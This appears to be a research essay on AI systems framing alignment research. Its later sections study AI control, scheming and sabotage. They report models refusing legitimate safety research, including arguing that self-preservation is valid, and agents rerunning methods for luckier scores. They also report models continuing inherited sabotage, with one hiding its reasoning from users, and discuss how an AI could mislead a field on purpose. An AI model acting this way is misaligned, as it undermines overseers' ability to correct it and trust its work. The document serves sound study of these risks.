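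Agreement among researchers is much weaker evidence if they might have taken their answer from the same source. Suppose that each of three researchers has a 50% chance of finding the right definition and otherwise picks at random from ten wrong ones. If they work separately and all agree, the chance that they are right is 99%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all three took their answer from one common source, which is itself right half the time. If they all agree, the chance that they are right is then only 76%. If the chance of a common source is 50%, it falls to 55%, barely above the 50% for a single researcher.

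The logicians were not fully independent, since Church, Kleene and Gödel knew one another's work. Church's proposal did not satisfy Gödel, but Turing's analysis persuaded him. Turing had given a reason to think that his machines could do everything a human calculator can, and no number of matching definitions could have replaced that reason. People also tried to find counterexamples to the definitions. Kleene tried to construct a computable function that Church's notation could not express, and became a supporter overnight when he saw why the standard method for doing so would fail.

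The vortex theorists agreed with one another as well, but they had all started from Kelvin's fluid.

### Where AI proposals differ

The table compares these theories with what the report has so far told about proposals from AI.

| | Human theories | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of elaboration | 16 years from Kelvin's lecture to J. J. Thomson's treatise | Seconds for the main equation in Hsu's paper, days for a whole project |
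| Number of proposals | A few rivals in a generation | 4,000 rough ideas per topic in the study by Si and colleagues, about 200 of them distinct |
| Fit to the reader's tastes | Partly luck, partly shared training | Encouraged by training on approval and by the wording of the request |
| Independence | Low for vortex atoms, fairly high for computability | Low within one model, uncertain between models |
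| Human advocate | The inventor, sometimes for decades | None until a researcher adopts the idea |
| Cost of dropping it | Reputations, students and years of work | Almost nothing before adoption, much the same as for human theories after it |

AI could expose a bad framework sooner by working out its consequences faster, but only if the framework's supporters have said in advance which result would make them abandon it. Supporters of the vortex atom could always say that the mathematics was too hard to finish. A system that did the calculations in a week would have removed that excuse, and Kelvin might have learned in 1867 that his rings were unstable. But the same system could also have produced hundreds of variants like FitzGerald's thick rings and worm-shaped vortices, which supporters could have adopted instead of giving up the theory.

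An AI can also present the same framework to a physicist as a phase transition and to an economist as a problem of incentives, so each version has to please fewer people. Kelvin's theory appealed to Cambridge mathematicians but hardly at all to Germans, so a large part of the scientific world went on with other work. Tailoring a framework to each field would remove this protection, which nineteenth-century physics had by accident.

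Lack of independence is probably the greatest weakness. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to contain more correlated errors than human research because models share weights, training data and training methods. If three models from three companies propose the same definition of deception, they may have converged on the truth, as the logicians did, or may have been trained on the same forum posts. Asking them to derive the definition from different starting points would be more informative than asking them all the same question.

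A framework proposed by AI has no advocate whose academic position depends on it, which is an advantage. Hicks, by contrast, was still publishing on vortex structures in 1923, long after physicists had turned to the quantum theory of the atom. But AI models can still show confirmation bias. The models that Petrov and colleagues tested accepted false theorems more readily when the theorems appeared to be their own, and a sycophantic model takes on the confirmation bias of its user. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay on AI-driven science, therefore goes too far when it lists freedom from confirmation bias among the advantages of AI systems.

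Too little attachment to a theory can also be a fault. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up reasonable hypotheses too soon. Kelvin's stubbornness wasted years, but some stubbornness is necessary because even good theories often fail their first tests.

The advantage ends once someone publishes the idea under their own name. Hsu defended GPT-5's equation much as any theorist would defend his own, so the best time to question an AI's framework is before anyone has published on it.

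### Do AI tools narrow research?

A field can recover from a bad framework more easily if some of its members never adopted it. If AI tools lead everyone towards the same ideas, fewer outsiders will remain to notice the mistake. The repetitive ideas in the study by Si and colleagues suggest this could happen. But those ideas came from one model answering the same request thousands of times, and researchers who bring their own questions may get more varied answers.

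Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, suggest more broadly that the growth in scientific papers may be part of what holds back progress. *Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025 on their site AI as Normal Technology, reports that the number of papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed level or declined. Their explanation is that scientists can read only so much, so when papers multiply, they rely on the famous ones and overlook new ideas. AI would then worsen the problem by making papers easier to produce.

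Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI could help flawed theories persist. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits. Improving those predictions would not have led anyone to put the Sun at the centre. They fear that machine learning will supply the equivalent of epicycles in many fields.

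They admit that every measure of progress is imperfect. For example, AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, does not count as disruptive under one popular measure of how disruptive papers are. The link between too many papers and slow progress is also a hypothesis, and other explanations exist. One of their suggestions is that universities might reward only work that is hard to automate, such as new theories or paradigms. This looks less safe than it did in 2025, because if language models can produce plausible paradigms on request, the rule would encourage researchers to publish them.

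Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found direct evidence of narrowing in an analysis of about 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations than those who did not, but AI-assisted research as a whole covered a nearly 5% smaller range of topics. The papers span decades, so much of this research used AI to analyse data rather than to propose ideas. AI also works best where data are plentiful, which could draw researchers to the same topics even if the tools suggested no ideas.

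In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in the literature as a whole, using about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each year, they drew random pairs of papers and measured how much their vocabularies differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. A drop in the average means a field's papers have become more alike.

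In mathematics and physics the average hardly changed. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. In health and life sciences it appeared to drop sharply after 2022, but much of that drop disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data sharing and authors' roles, which journals had begun to require. A study that kept those phrases could have reported the drop as proof that AI was making medicine uniform.

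After 2022, 796 of 14,484 common words, including "underscore" and "establish", became markedly more frequent in papers. The overall variety of vocabulary did not change as sharply, and the density of scientific terms continued to rise. Bekkerman and colleagues conclude that science has not changed course dramatically so far.

That is good evidence against a sudden, general narrowing up to 2025. It is weaker evidence about frameworks, because average distance is a poor way to detect them. If a new framework spread to 10% of a field's papers, two papers drawn at random would both use it only 1% of the time. If sharing the framework reduced the distance between two papers from 0.98 to 0.80, the field's average would fall by just 0.0018. The samples were large enough to detect such a change, but it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a new set of stock phrases. The papers also predate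 the more independent research systems of 2026.

AI can also widen a search. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Jeannot, it used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Mathematicians could check the counterexamples, so the unfamiliar approach didn't stop them from accepting the result. In fields where reviewers judge ideas mainly by argument, they may favor approaches that resemble what they already believe over unfamiliar ones.

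A misleading framework may affect too few researchers for surveys of millions of papers to detect. Little more than a dozen researchers actively worked on the vortex atom over thirty years, and although they included some of the best physicists in Britain, their work would barely have registered in a survey of Victorian science.

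## What could go wrong if AI systems frame the problems of alignment research?

Physicists could spend thirty years finding out whether atoms were vortex rings because little depended on the answer. Alignment researchers may have much less time, because AI companies plan to use AI systems for part of the research they will rely on to decide whether the next system is safe to release. If one of those systems supplies a misleading framework, a company could release a dangerous successor while believing it had solved the alignment problem. Critics and defenders of the plan disagree about how likely this is, largely because they disagree about how much of alignment research anyone can check.

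### Slop accepted as a solution

AI control research tries to stop powerful AI systems from doing serious harm even if that is their goal. It guards against scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025) that this work addresses a fairly small part of the danger. He simplifies the future into two stages. First comes an AI roughly as capable as a person, which can greatly speed up research. Later comes superintelligence, far more capable than any human, which he expects to be deadly unless somebody has already solved some hard technical problems. He thinks the first AI probably won't kill everyone itself, but people will ask it to solve those problems.

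In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers most likely, a company's alignment team makes that request and the AI returns slop, work that looks competent at first sight but does not solve the problem it claims to solve. Neither the AI nor anyone at the company is trying to deceive anyone. The team cannot test the proposal on a superintelligence without risking the disaster it wants to prevent, and its members have little experience to judge by because they have only worked on weaker systems. They decide that the problem is solved, the company builds the superintelligence, and no one discovers the mistake in time.

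In one variant, the AI produces clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work, because training for approval tends to make AIs sycophantic. In another, a researcher asks the AI to attack its own proposal or to prove that the proposal will succeed. The answers satisfy the team but contain subtle, fatal gaps, because finding an argument the team will accept is much easier than finding a solution. A tool that detects scheming would not help in either case, because an AI with no hidden objective can still be wrong.

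Adding more stages between the first useful AI and superintelligence doesn't change the argument much, since each generation would have to help align the next, and an early mistake could carry through to every later one. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but he claims that most of the danger lies elsewhere, though he doesn't calculate how much. His argument depends on two assumptions that others dispute: that superintelligence is deadly by default, and that the team will have no good way to check what the AI gives it.

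### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, the group most associated with AI control, replied in a comment on Wentworth's post. He called the post a reasonable account of AI control's main limitations, but it did not persuade him that control should receive less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He thought that stopping an early AI from escaping or from sabotaging research on a massive scale was robustly good. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, and wanted separate work on getting it out of AIs that are not scheming.

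Both dangers can matter because people have to survive both. Another reader illustrated this with invented numbers. If the early risk is 10% and the later risk 99%, the chance of surviving both is 0.9%. Spending that halves the early risk raises that chance to 0.95%, while spending that cuts the later risk from 99% to 98% raises it to 1.8%. On these figures Wentworth's priority looks right, though the reader concluded that both kinds of work deserved money. If both risks were 10%, halving either would help equally. The disagreement therefore depends on the relative size of the two risks, and Shlegeris acknowledged that he had not justified an estimate in any detail.

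Shlegeris thought slop would be much harder to deal with if the AI was also scheming. Wentworth doubted that an AI at that stage would scheme competently enough for this to be the main obstacle. Shlegeris then proposed a way to catch occasional lies about numerical questions that would take a person eight hours to answer. The user would ask for the AI's reasoning, ask the question again in different words, and check whether the two answers agreed. Wentworth replied that an AI could easily give the same wrong answer twice if the mistake was natural or if most experts in the field already made it. For the same reason, a framework that fits a field's existing views would pass the test.

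About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their crux but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

### How a wrong assessment could survive until release

Bowkis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 with a more explicit argument. They imagine a company in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next, beginning with an agent that is not scheming. The research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming either. The paper sets aside the possibility of sabotage, and also the possibility that people and agents find no solution and know it. It concentrates on an assessment that looks convincing and is wrong, and the argument has four premises:

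1. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they measure proxies for it.
2. Deciding what the proxies imply is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.
3. Errors in AI research are likely to be harder to spot than errors in human research.
4. The company may release the next system before anyone finds the error.

The first premise describes the main difference between alignment research and research on making AI more capable. A company that wants a better programmer can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, and the score measures what the company wants fairly well. An alignment team can raise an honesty score in the same way, but it still has to judge what the score implies.

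Tasks that look well defined also involve such judgements. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations, how to interpret what the model does and which results to report. Reviewers may check the agent's code carefully and never examine those choices.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the third premise. Three are optimization pressure, errors unlike any a human would make, and mistakes that agents share because they have the same weights, data and training. The fourth is that agents can produce far more studies than people can read with care. Hurried reviewers miss more errors, and the number of studies makes it harder to trace how one depends on another. The fifth is that a method for aligning superintelligence may rest on concepts that people cannot follow, in which case no reviewer could find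 an error in it, however long they looked.

These predictions are not equally well supported. The clear but flawed proofs that mathematics referees rejected are some evidence of optimization pressure, but the last reason concerns systems that do not exist yet. The experts who graded two AI-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues had no trouble rejecting them, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Reviewers can also read an AI agent's complete log and run the agent again, which is impossible with a human colleague.

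The argument depends most on its fourth premise. If a misaligned system misbehaved in small, visible ways after release, the company could withdraw it and look for the fault in its framework. Current models often reveal their misalignment by stating their intentions or doing something obviously deceptive. The argument therefore requires a future system that can do great harm before showing any such sign. Tests on current models cannot establish whether that will happen, so caution is justified, but the premise remains unproved.

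### When agents choose what to measure

Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage in which people would choose the targets and broad directions, and agents would work within them. At a later stage, agents would invent the research paradigms and metrics, so AI systems would be supplying the field's frameworks. People would then evaluate the results much as a funding body evaluates the work it has paid for.

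Their example of a paradigm with its own metric is weak-to-strong generalization, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023. The problem it represents is how people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. In the experiments, a weak model stands in for the people and a strong model for the AI. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's imperfect answers and measure the "performance gap recovered":

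(score after training on the weak model's answers − weak model's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 81% when trained on the weak model's answers, the strong model has recovered 21 of a possible 30 points, or 70% of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that proposed ideas for this problem, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and the metric, and had published the metric's weaknesses. The OpenAI team warned that a future system may imitate human errors more readily than today's strong models imitate a weak model's errors, because it will have read so many examples of human error. A method could then recover most of the gap in the experiment and much less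 in real use, and an agent that works only to raise its score would have no way to discover this.

A metric invented by an agent might have a similar weakness that nobody has published. Suppose an agent proposes to measure "goal stability", the share of differently worded questions to which a model gives the same account of its goals. The idea is attractive because a model that keeps changing its account does seem less trustworthy. Other agents then try 500 training methods and raise the score from 60% to 95%. Every measurement is accurate, but the easiest way to raise the score is to train the model to recite one account of its goals, whatever it would actually do. Researchers may have been able to learn something about safety from the score before anyone optimized it, but afterwards it mostly measures how well the model has memorized that account. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the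 principle that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect metrics that agents invent to contain more hard-to-spot flaws than metrics that people invent, but this is a guess, since nobody has compared the two. They also point out that each flaw would affect all later research that optimizes the metric. That applies to human metrics as well, but a field of human researchers would take years to try 500 methods and would have more time to become suspicious.

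### Ten studies that share a framework

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same account of how AI systems behave. Their example is the persona selection model, which explains a system's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If that model is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

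A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that before any study there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model is scheming. Ten studies then find evidence against scheming, and each halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, to 1 to 4,096, which is a chance of about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one framework, which has a 30% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a model passes every test whether or not it is scheming. If the framework is right, a scheming model passes each test half the time, and all ten with a probability of 1/1,024. A scheming model's overall chance of passing all ten is then 0.3 + 0.7/1,024, or about 0.301. If a model that is not scheming always passes, the odds of scheming become 0.25 × 0.301, or about 0.075. This gives a chance of scheming of about 7%, nearly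 300 times the first answer.

The table extends the example. Every framework in it has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

| Favourable evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Ten independent studies, no doubt about frameworks | 0.02% |
| Ten studies on one framework | 7.0% |
| A hundred studies on one framework | 7.0% |
| Five studies on each of two frameworks | 2.5% |
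| One study on each of ten frameworks | 0.3% |

Adding ninety studies on the same framework barely reduces the risk, but moving half of the original ten to a second framework cuts it by nearly two thirds. Agents can easily supply the extra studies, but a second framework is harder to get, particularly if the agents that propose it learned from the same data as those that proposed the first.

The 30% is an assumption, and a team that had worked within a framework for years would probably choose a lower number. Few physicists of the 1870s would have put the chance that the aether theory was wrong as high as 30%. If the team started from 1%, the same ten studies would appear to leave a risk of about 0.3%.

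The calculation also assumes that a harmless model never fails a test. If it fails each sound test 10% of the time, and each favourable result still halves the odds, ten passes out of ten leave a risk of about 12%. A perfect record is then a little suspicious, because tests that no model can fail would always produce one.

Real frameworks are seldom wholly right or wrong, and studies can depend on one another in ways that are harder to see than a shared theory. These dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would stop being good evidence at once. Asking an agent to choose the few most important studies would make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of what is important. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a method that forecasters and safety engineers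 sometimes use, which is to draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on one another, although it can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

### Checkable research first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can check most of the alignment research that companies need soon. He distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments can correct, from conceptual research, which neither experiment nor formal proof can settle, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. The distinction is about how people check the research, not how much thought it took, so Einstein's relativity doesn't count as conceptual.

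Scientists have a good record of judging empirical work, and Carlsmith expects companies can automate empirical alignment research about as well as biology or physics. He worries more about conceptual research. Philosophers and people who forecast the distant future disagree for decades, so human approval is weak evidence that an argument in those fields is right.

Carlsmith's plan is to use the first kind of research to make the second safer. Once AI agents can do empirical work as well as the best human researchers, companies would have them test ways of checking AI work, such as having models debate each other or splitting large tasks into small ones. The agents would also examine models' internals and study how models behave on tasks harder than those they trained on. For example, researchers could train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and measure how it does at difficulty 2, where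 they can still check the answers. This would help them predict how it does at difficulty 3, where they can't. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers won't require a major conceptual advance beyond the reach of experiment. He grants that any safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement.

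One reader objected that an AI might learn to produce research that looks good to people instead of research that is good, and that the two would be indistinguishable at difficulties 1 and 2. This objection is serious if human approval decides the scores at those levels, but much weaker if experiments or known answers do, because a model that had only learned to produce what people like would fail wherever people tend to be wrong. The plan therefore needs test problems with known answers that human judges often get wrong.

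Another reader thought Carlsmith underestimated how much ordinary science depends on concepts, and gave an example from neuroscience. Published figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal include about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. According to the reader, one experiment measured something else, apparently how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggests this explanation, someone can test it. The reader answered that people can check an AI's claim only when it says a paper is missing something, not when it says nothing is missing.

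That asymmetry matters for frameworks because a misleading one may lack a concept that nobody has named. Carlsmith answered that, as long as the AI is not scheming, getting it to suggest what is missing should be about as hard in alignment as in other fields, and the reader roughly agreed. If training cannot teach AI systems to notice missing concepts, their work in biology will suffer too.

Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, since sycophancy and cheating spoil AI work in every industry. But companies can often pay for outcomes without learning to judge the work. One critic imagined giving an AI $100,000 and, if it returned a billion, waiting a year to check that it had broken no laws before rewarding it. The owner would never need to understand the business plan. An alignment team cannot wait for the outcome, so the market may not pay for the methods it needs.

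### Training AI to seek the truth

A common objection to automating alignment research is "garbage in, garbage out": people who don't know how to align a superintelligence would train AI on their own poor ideas and get the same ideas back. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer replies that developers don't need to have the right beliefs themselves, as long as they can recognize when an AI is improving its own beliefs, for instance by changing its mind when the evidence changes and by identifying the important uncertainties.

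Developers would grade agents on these habits using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether to outlaw guns. Developers would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and put important decisions, such as whether to release a model, to the whole group, which would research and debate them at length. To test the training, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 and check whether the agents forecast events better than people do and rediscover the main results of several fields.

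Clymer finds it plausible that AI will be extremely sycophantic by default, and he says his method fails if the agents are seriously misaligned at the start or become so as their work gets harder. He aims only for agents that reach better conclusions than people otherwise would. By that standard, an AI that adopts a bad framework does no damage if human researchers would have adopted it too. But if Bowkis and colleagues' five reasons are right, the AI's mistakes would be harder to find than the human ones.

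One commenter told Clymer that he had misread his critics, who used "slop" to mean work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work, not careless work. Clymer replied that his agents would learn to find subtle faults, to the extent that people can identify them. His reply doesn't address the faults that people cannot identify, which cause the most concern in an unsettled field. The test on withheld papers has a related limit, because it measures whether an agent can rediscover the main results that the alignment field has accepted. If those results rest on a mistaken framework, the agent will score well by making the same mistake.

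Another commenter pointed out that AI can speed up alignment research without people deferring to it. He guessed that cheap, fast agents that can handle a week's work at a time, but have no interesting ideas, could make safety research five to ten times faster. Such agents would leave the frameworks to people. A sceptic replied that this would require agents to do more than 90% of the work, and that too much of alignment consists of understanding the problem.

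The arithmetic supports the sceptic on one point. If agents do a fraction p of the work in almost no time, the whole project goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast, so it goes five times as fast at 80% and ten times as fast at 90%. But if framing problems and interpreting results takes 40% of a team's time, and people still do that work themselves, the project can go at most 2.5 times as fast. A company racing its competitors would therefore be tempted to let agents frame the problems too.

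### Would breakthroughs elsewhere be reassuring?

A reader of Wentworth's post asked why companies would not test their AI on problems that are easy to check. The reader argued that once an AI has solved old puzzles in physics or biology and made surprising predictions that came true, people will know it can produce more than slop. Carlsmith's view supports a version of this argument, since an AI that does good work across the sciences must have overcome many of the same difficulties in evaluation.

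Wentworth expects the same AI to make verifiable breakthroughs in other fields but produce slop in alignment, because training reliably rewards correct answers only where someone can check them. When a reader suggested that a capable AI would at least know when it was producing slop, Wentworth doubted it. He argued that a language model that can imitate an excellent researcher under one prompt may imitate a mediocre one under another, without considering what the excellent researcher would have written.

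The record so far fits parts of both views. An OpenAI model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture was more than slop, and mathematicians could check it. But the false proofs in *Beyond Benchmarks* came from models that were also good at real research questions, so even within mathematics one model can produce both. Success on checkable problems is good evidence that an AI can do excellent research, but weaker evidence that it will do so when nobody can tell excellent research from bad. The reader's argument would be much stronger if models did nearly as well in fields where results are slow or hard to check as they do in fields where checking is quick and easy.

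### Ten failures that people knew how to measure

The best evidence for the optimists is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The researchers asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and shared their results.

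Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The agents' score for a method was the geometric mean of the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark, so a method that achieved 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero. A separate evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but it could miss a drop of around ten points.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. For each fault, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They continued to work on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in most cases, in conversations where another AI invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, although Sonnet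 5 had been optimizing for that audit.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

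A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had just rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the winning methods involved cheating.

This is good support for Carlsmith's claim that companies can automate a large part of empirical alignment research. It is also consistent with Bowkis and colleagues, because people framed the problems. They chose the ten faults, decided what behaviour counted as each one, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from every benchmark before accepting it. Chen and colleagues propose the same division of labour for the future, in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. They caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

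When the agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over to new tests. People had avoided this problem because they already knew several ways each fault can appear. Researchers may have only one test, or none, for a fault they have just noticed.

The agents' search for methods was also narrow. 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, and 95% of those for power seeking, came from the family that dominated the published literature on that problem. Chen and colleagues had two more agents work under a rule that rejected methods that weren't novel enough. In the conversations with invented situations, the new method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, while the new method for sycophancy did worse. Both new methods had scored at least as well as the old ones on the benchmarks, so a second kind of test was needed to show which one was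 an improvement.

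## Could an AI mislead a field on purpose, and would sabotage evaluations show it?

Wentworth regards scheming as the smaller danger, but an AI that wanted alignment research to fail could do a lot of damage by proposing a bad framework, because researchers can work accurately within one for years. No AI is known to have done this. An AI would need a motive, enough foresight to know which directions are unproductive, and a proposal good enough for researchers to adopt. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute provide some evidence about motive, but hardly any about foresight or adoption.

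### Misleading without a false statement

Suppose a team asks an AI for a research programme on deception, and the AI proposes defining deception as a model saying something it has reason to think false. This definition is clear and measurable, and it covers much deception. But it leaves out cases in which a model deceives by choosing which true things to say, so a team that adopts it will not measure them. A reviewer who checks the proposal line by line will find nothing untrue, because a definition is a decision about how to use a word and can be unwise without being false.

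An honest AI might make the same proposal, since starting with the simpler case is often sensible. The dishonest AI differs only in expecting another approach to work better and not saying so. Its only lie might be to call the programme the most promising available, and a reviewer could expose that lie only by finding out what the AI really expected. By contrast, when someone makes a single study reach a wrong result, there is at least a right result to compare it with.

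### How demanding are the three conditions?

There is some evidence that a model could have a motive to mislead a field. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a summary of work with the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests across frontier models. Such tests show that a model can act this way when a situation is designed to elicit it, but not that the model has a lasting goal. A misleading framework takes a long time to do damage, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. The model would therefore have to care about something beyond its own use, such as the fate of its successors, a possibility raised in UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. A model might also have a smaller aim, such as steering one team away from research that the model objects to.

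Foresight is harder to assess, because in an unsettled field nobody knows much about which directions will work. Suppose a team will follow an AI's advice on which of two frameworks to adopt, and only one is productive. If the AI can identify the productive one with probability q, the team chooses well with probability q when the AI is honest and 1 − q when it is dishonest. At q = 0.5 dishonesty makes no difference, because the advice is worthless. Dishonesty lowers the team's chance of choosing well by 20 percentage points at q = 0.6 and by 80 at q = 0.9. An AI that can give useful advice about frameworks can therefore also mislead.

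Current models may not have much of this foresight. GPT-4.1 overrated its own novel theories in the backtest by Jansen and colleagues, and a model that cannot recognize its bad theories will struggle to pick one on purpose. But GPT-4.1 is now an old model. An AI also needs little foresight in a field where nine in ten research directions fail, because it can avoid the one it thinks best. Even a well-informed saboteur could fail, because wrong frameworks sometimes lead to useful discoveries.

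Getting a framework adopted is hard because researchers ignore most new ones, whoever proposes them. But a framework can do harm even if only part of a field adopts it. If a company relies on one alignment team to decide whether its next system is safe, only that team has to accept the framework. Later agents may then pick it up from the team's documents without being persuaded.

A sycophantic or mistaken proposal only has to be attractive enough for researchers to adopt it. A deliberately misleading one also requires motive and foresight, so it is probably the least likely of the three at present. More capable models will probably have better foresight and write more convincing proposals, so this could change. A lack of motive would then be the main thing preventing deliberate misleading, so evidence about motive is worth having even if it is incomplete.

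### A simulated AI laboratory

The Institute published its first round of tests in November 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers placed models in a simulated AI company and gave them research tasks they could have sabotaged. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

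The simulation used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model simulates another's environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the evaluator, writing the user's messages and making up the results of any commands the tested model ran. If the tested model refused a task or produced text saying it might be in a test, the evaluator could go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. The Institute added instructions and tools that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in use for internal research at the company.

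Each scenario combined a research goal with a method. The goal might be to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, or to stop it from reporting its users to the authorities without good reason. The method might be to write training examples, summarize experiments or choose a monitoring system. Souly and colleagues also varied whether the research would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Another language model graded the transcripts, using notes on what good work, poor work and sabotage would look like in each scenario.

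The grader flagged a small share of the transcripts. People reviewed a subset of these and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the model gave sensible reasons for an imperfect choice. Souly and colleagues could not completely rule out sabotage in these cases, but thought it more likely that the models had occasionally misunderstood the task. They therefore reported no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

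However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. They sometimes objected to the purpose of the research, arguing, for example, that a model's wish to preserve itself can be valid or that models should be free to report wrongdoing. They also objected to taking part in their own training and to making large changes without human approval. Opus 4.1 refused far less often, and Souly and colleagues saw no similar refusals from GPT-5.

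The goal of the research affected refusals much more than the threat of replacement did. The overall refusal rate stayed about the same when a scenario said the research would change another model. This is weak evidence against self-preservation as the reason for refusing, although a model might still have expected the other model to replace it.

The refusals also occurred outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format descriptions of the scenarios for the Institute's report because it did not want to assist research involving deception. An open refusal differs from sabotage because the researcher learns about the objection and can ask someone else. But the refusals show that some models have preferences about which safety research people should do, and a model that hid such preferences could have a motive to mislead.

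### Sabotage already under way

The Institute reported a second round in April 2026. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. This time they ran the models inside Claude Code itself. According to UK AISI's blog post of the same title, the models faced 297 scenarios and had to complete each task without human help.

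None of the four models sabotaged a task unprompted. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview almost never refused, though all four sometimes completed only part of a task. The Institute calls the fall in refusals an improvement, which it is for a company that needs the work done. The fall is harder to interpret as evidence about motive, since a model may stop refusing because it no longer objects or because it has learned not to voice its objections.

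A new test examined whether a model would continue sabotage that had already begun, or point it out and correct it. Another model wrote realistic records of research in which an assistant had started to undermine the task. The Institute cut these records off at various points and had the tested model carry on as though the earlier work were its own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

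Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview's private reasoning conflicted with what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Institute does not know what caused the difference. These cases show that the model can sustain a deception it did not start, but they do not show that it has a motive to start one.

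Opus 4.7's result looks the most reassuring, but the model may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Kirk and colleagues found that it raised this possibility unprompted notably more often. The models seldom recognized that the earlier work was not theirs, so such recognition probably doesn't explain the low rates. The Institute considers this test less direct evidence than the first because a model may rarely meet such a situation in real use, though it could inherit another model's unfinished work.

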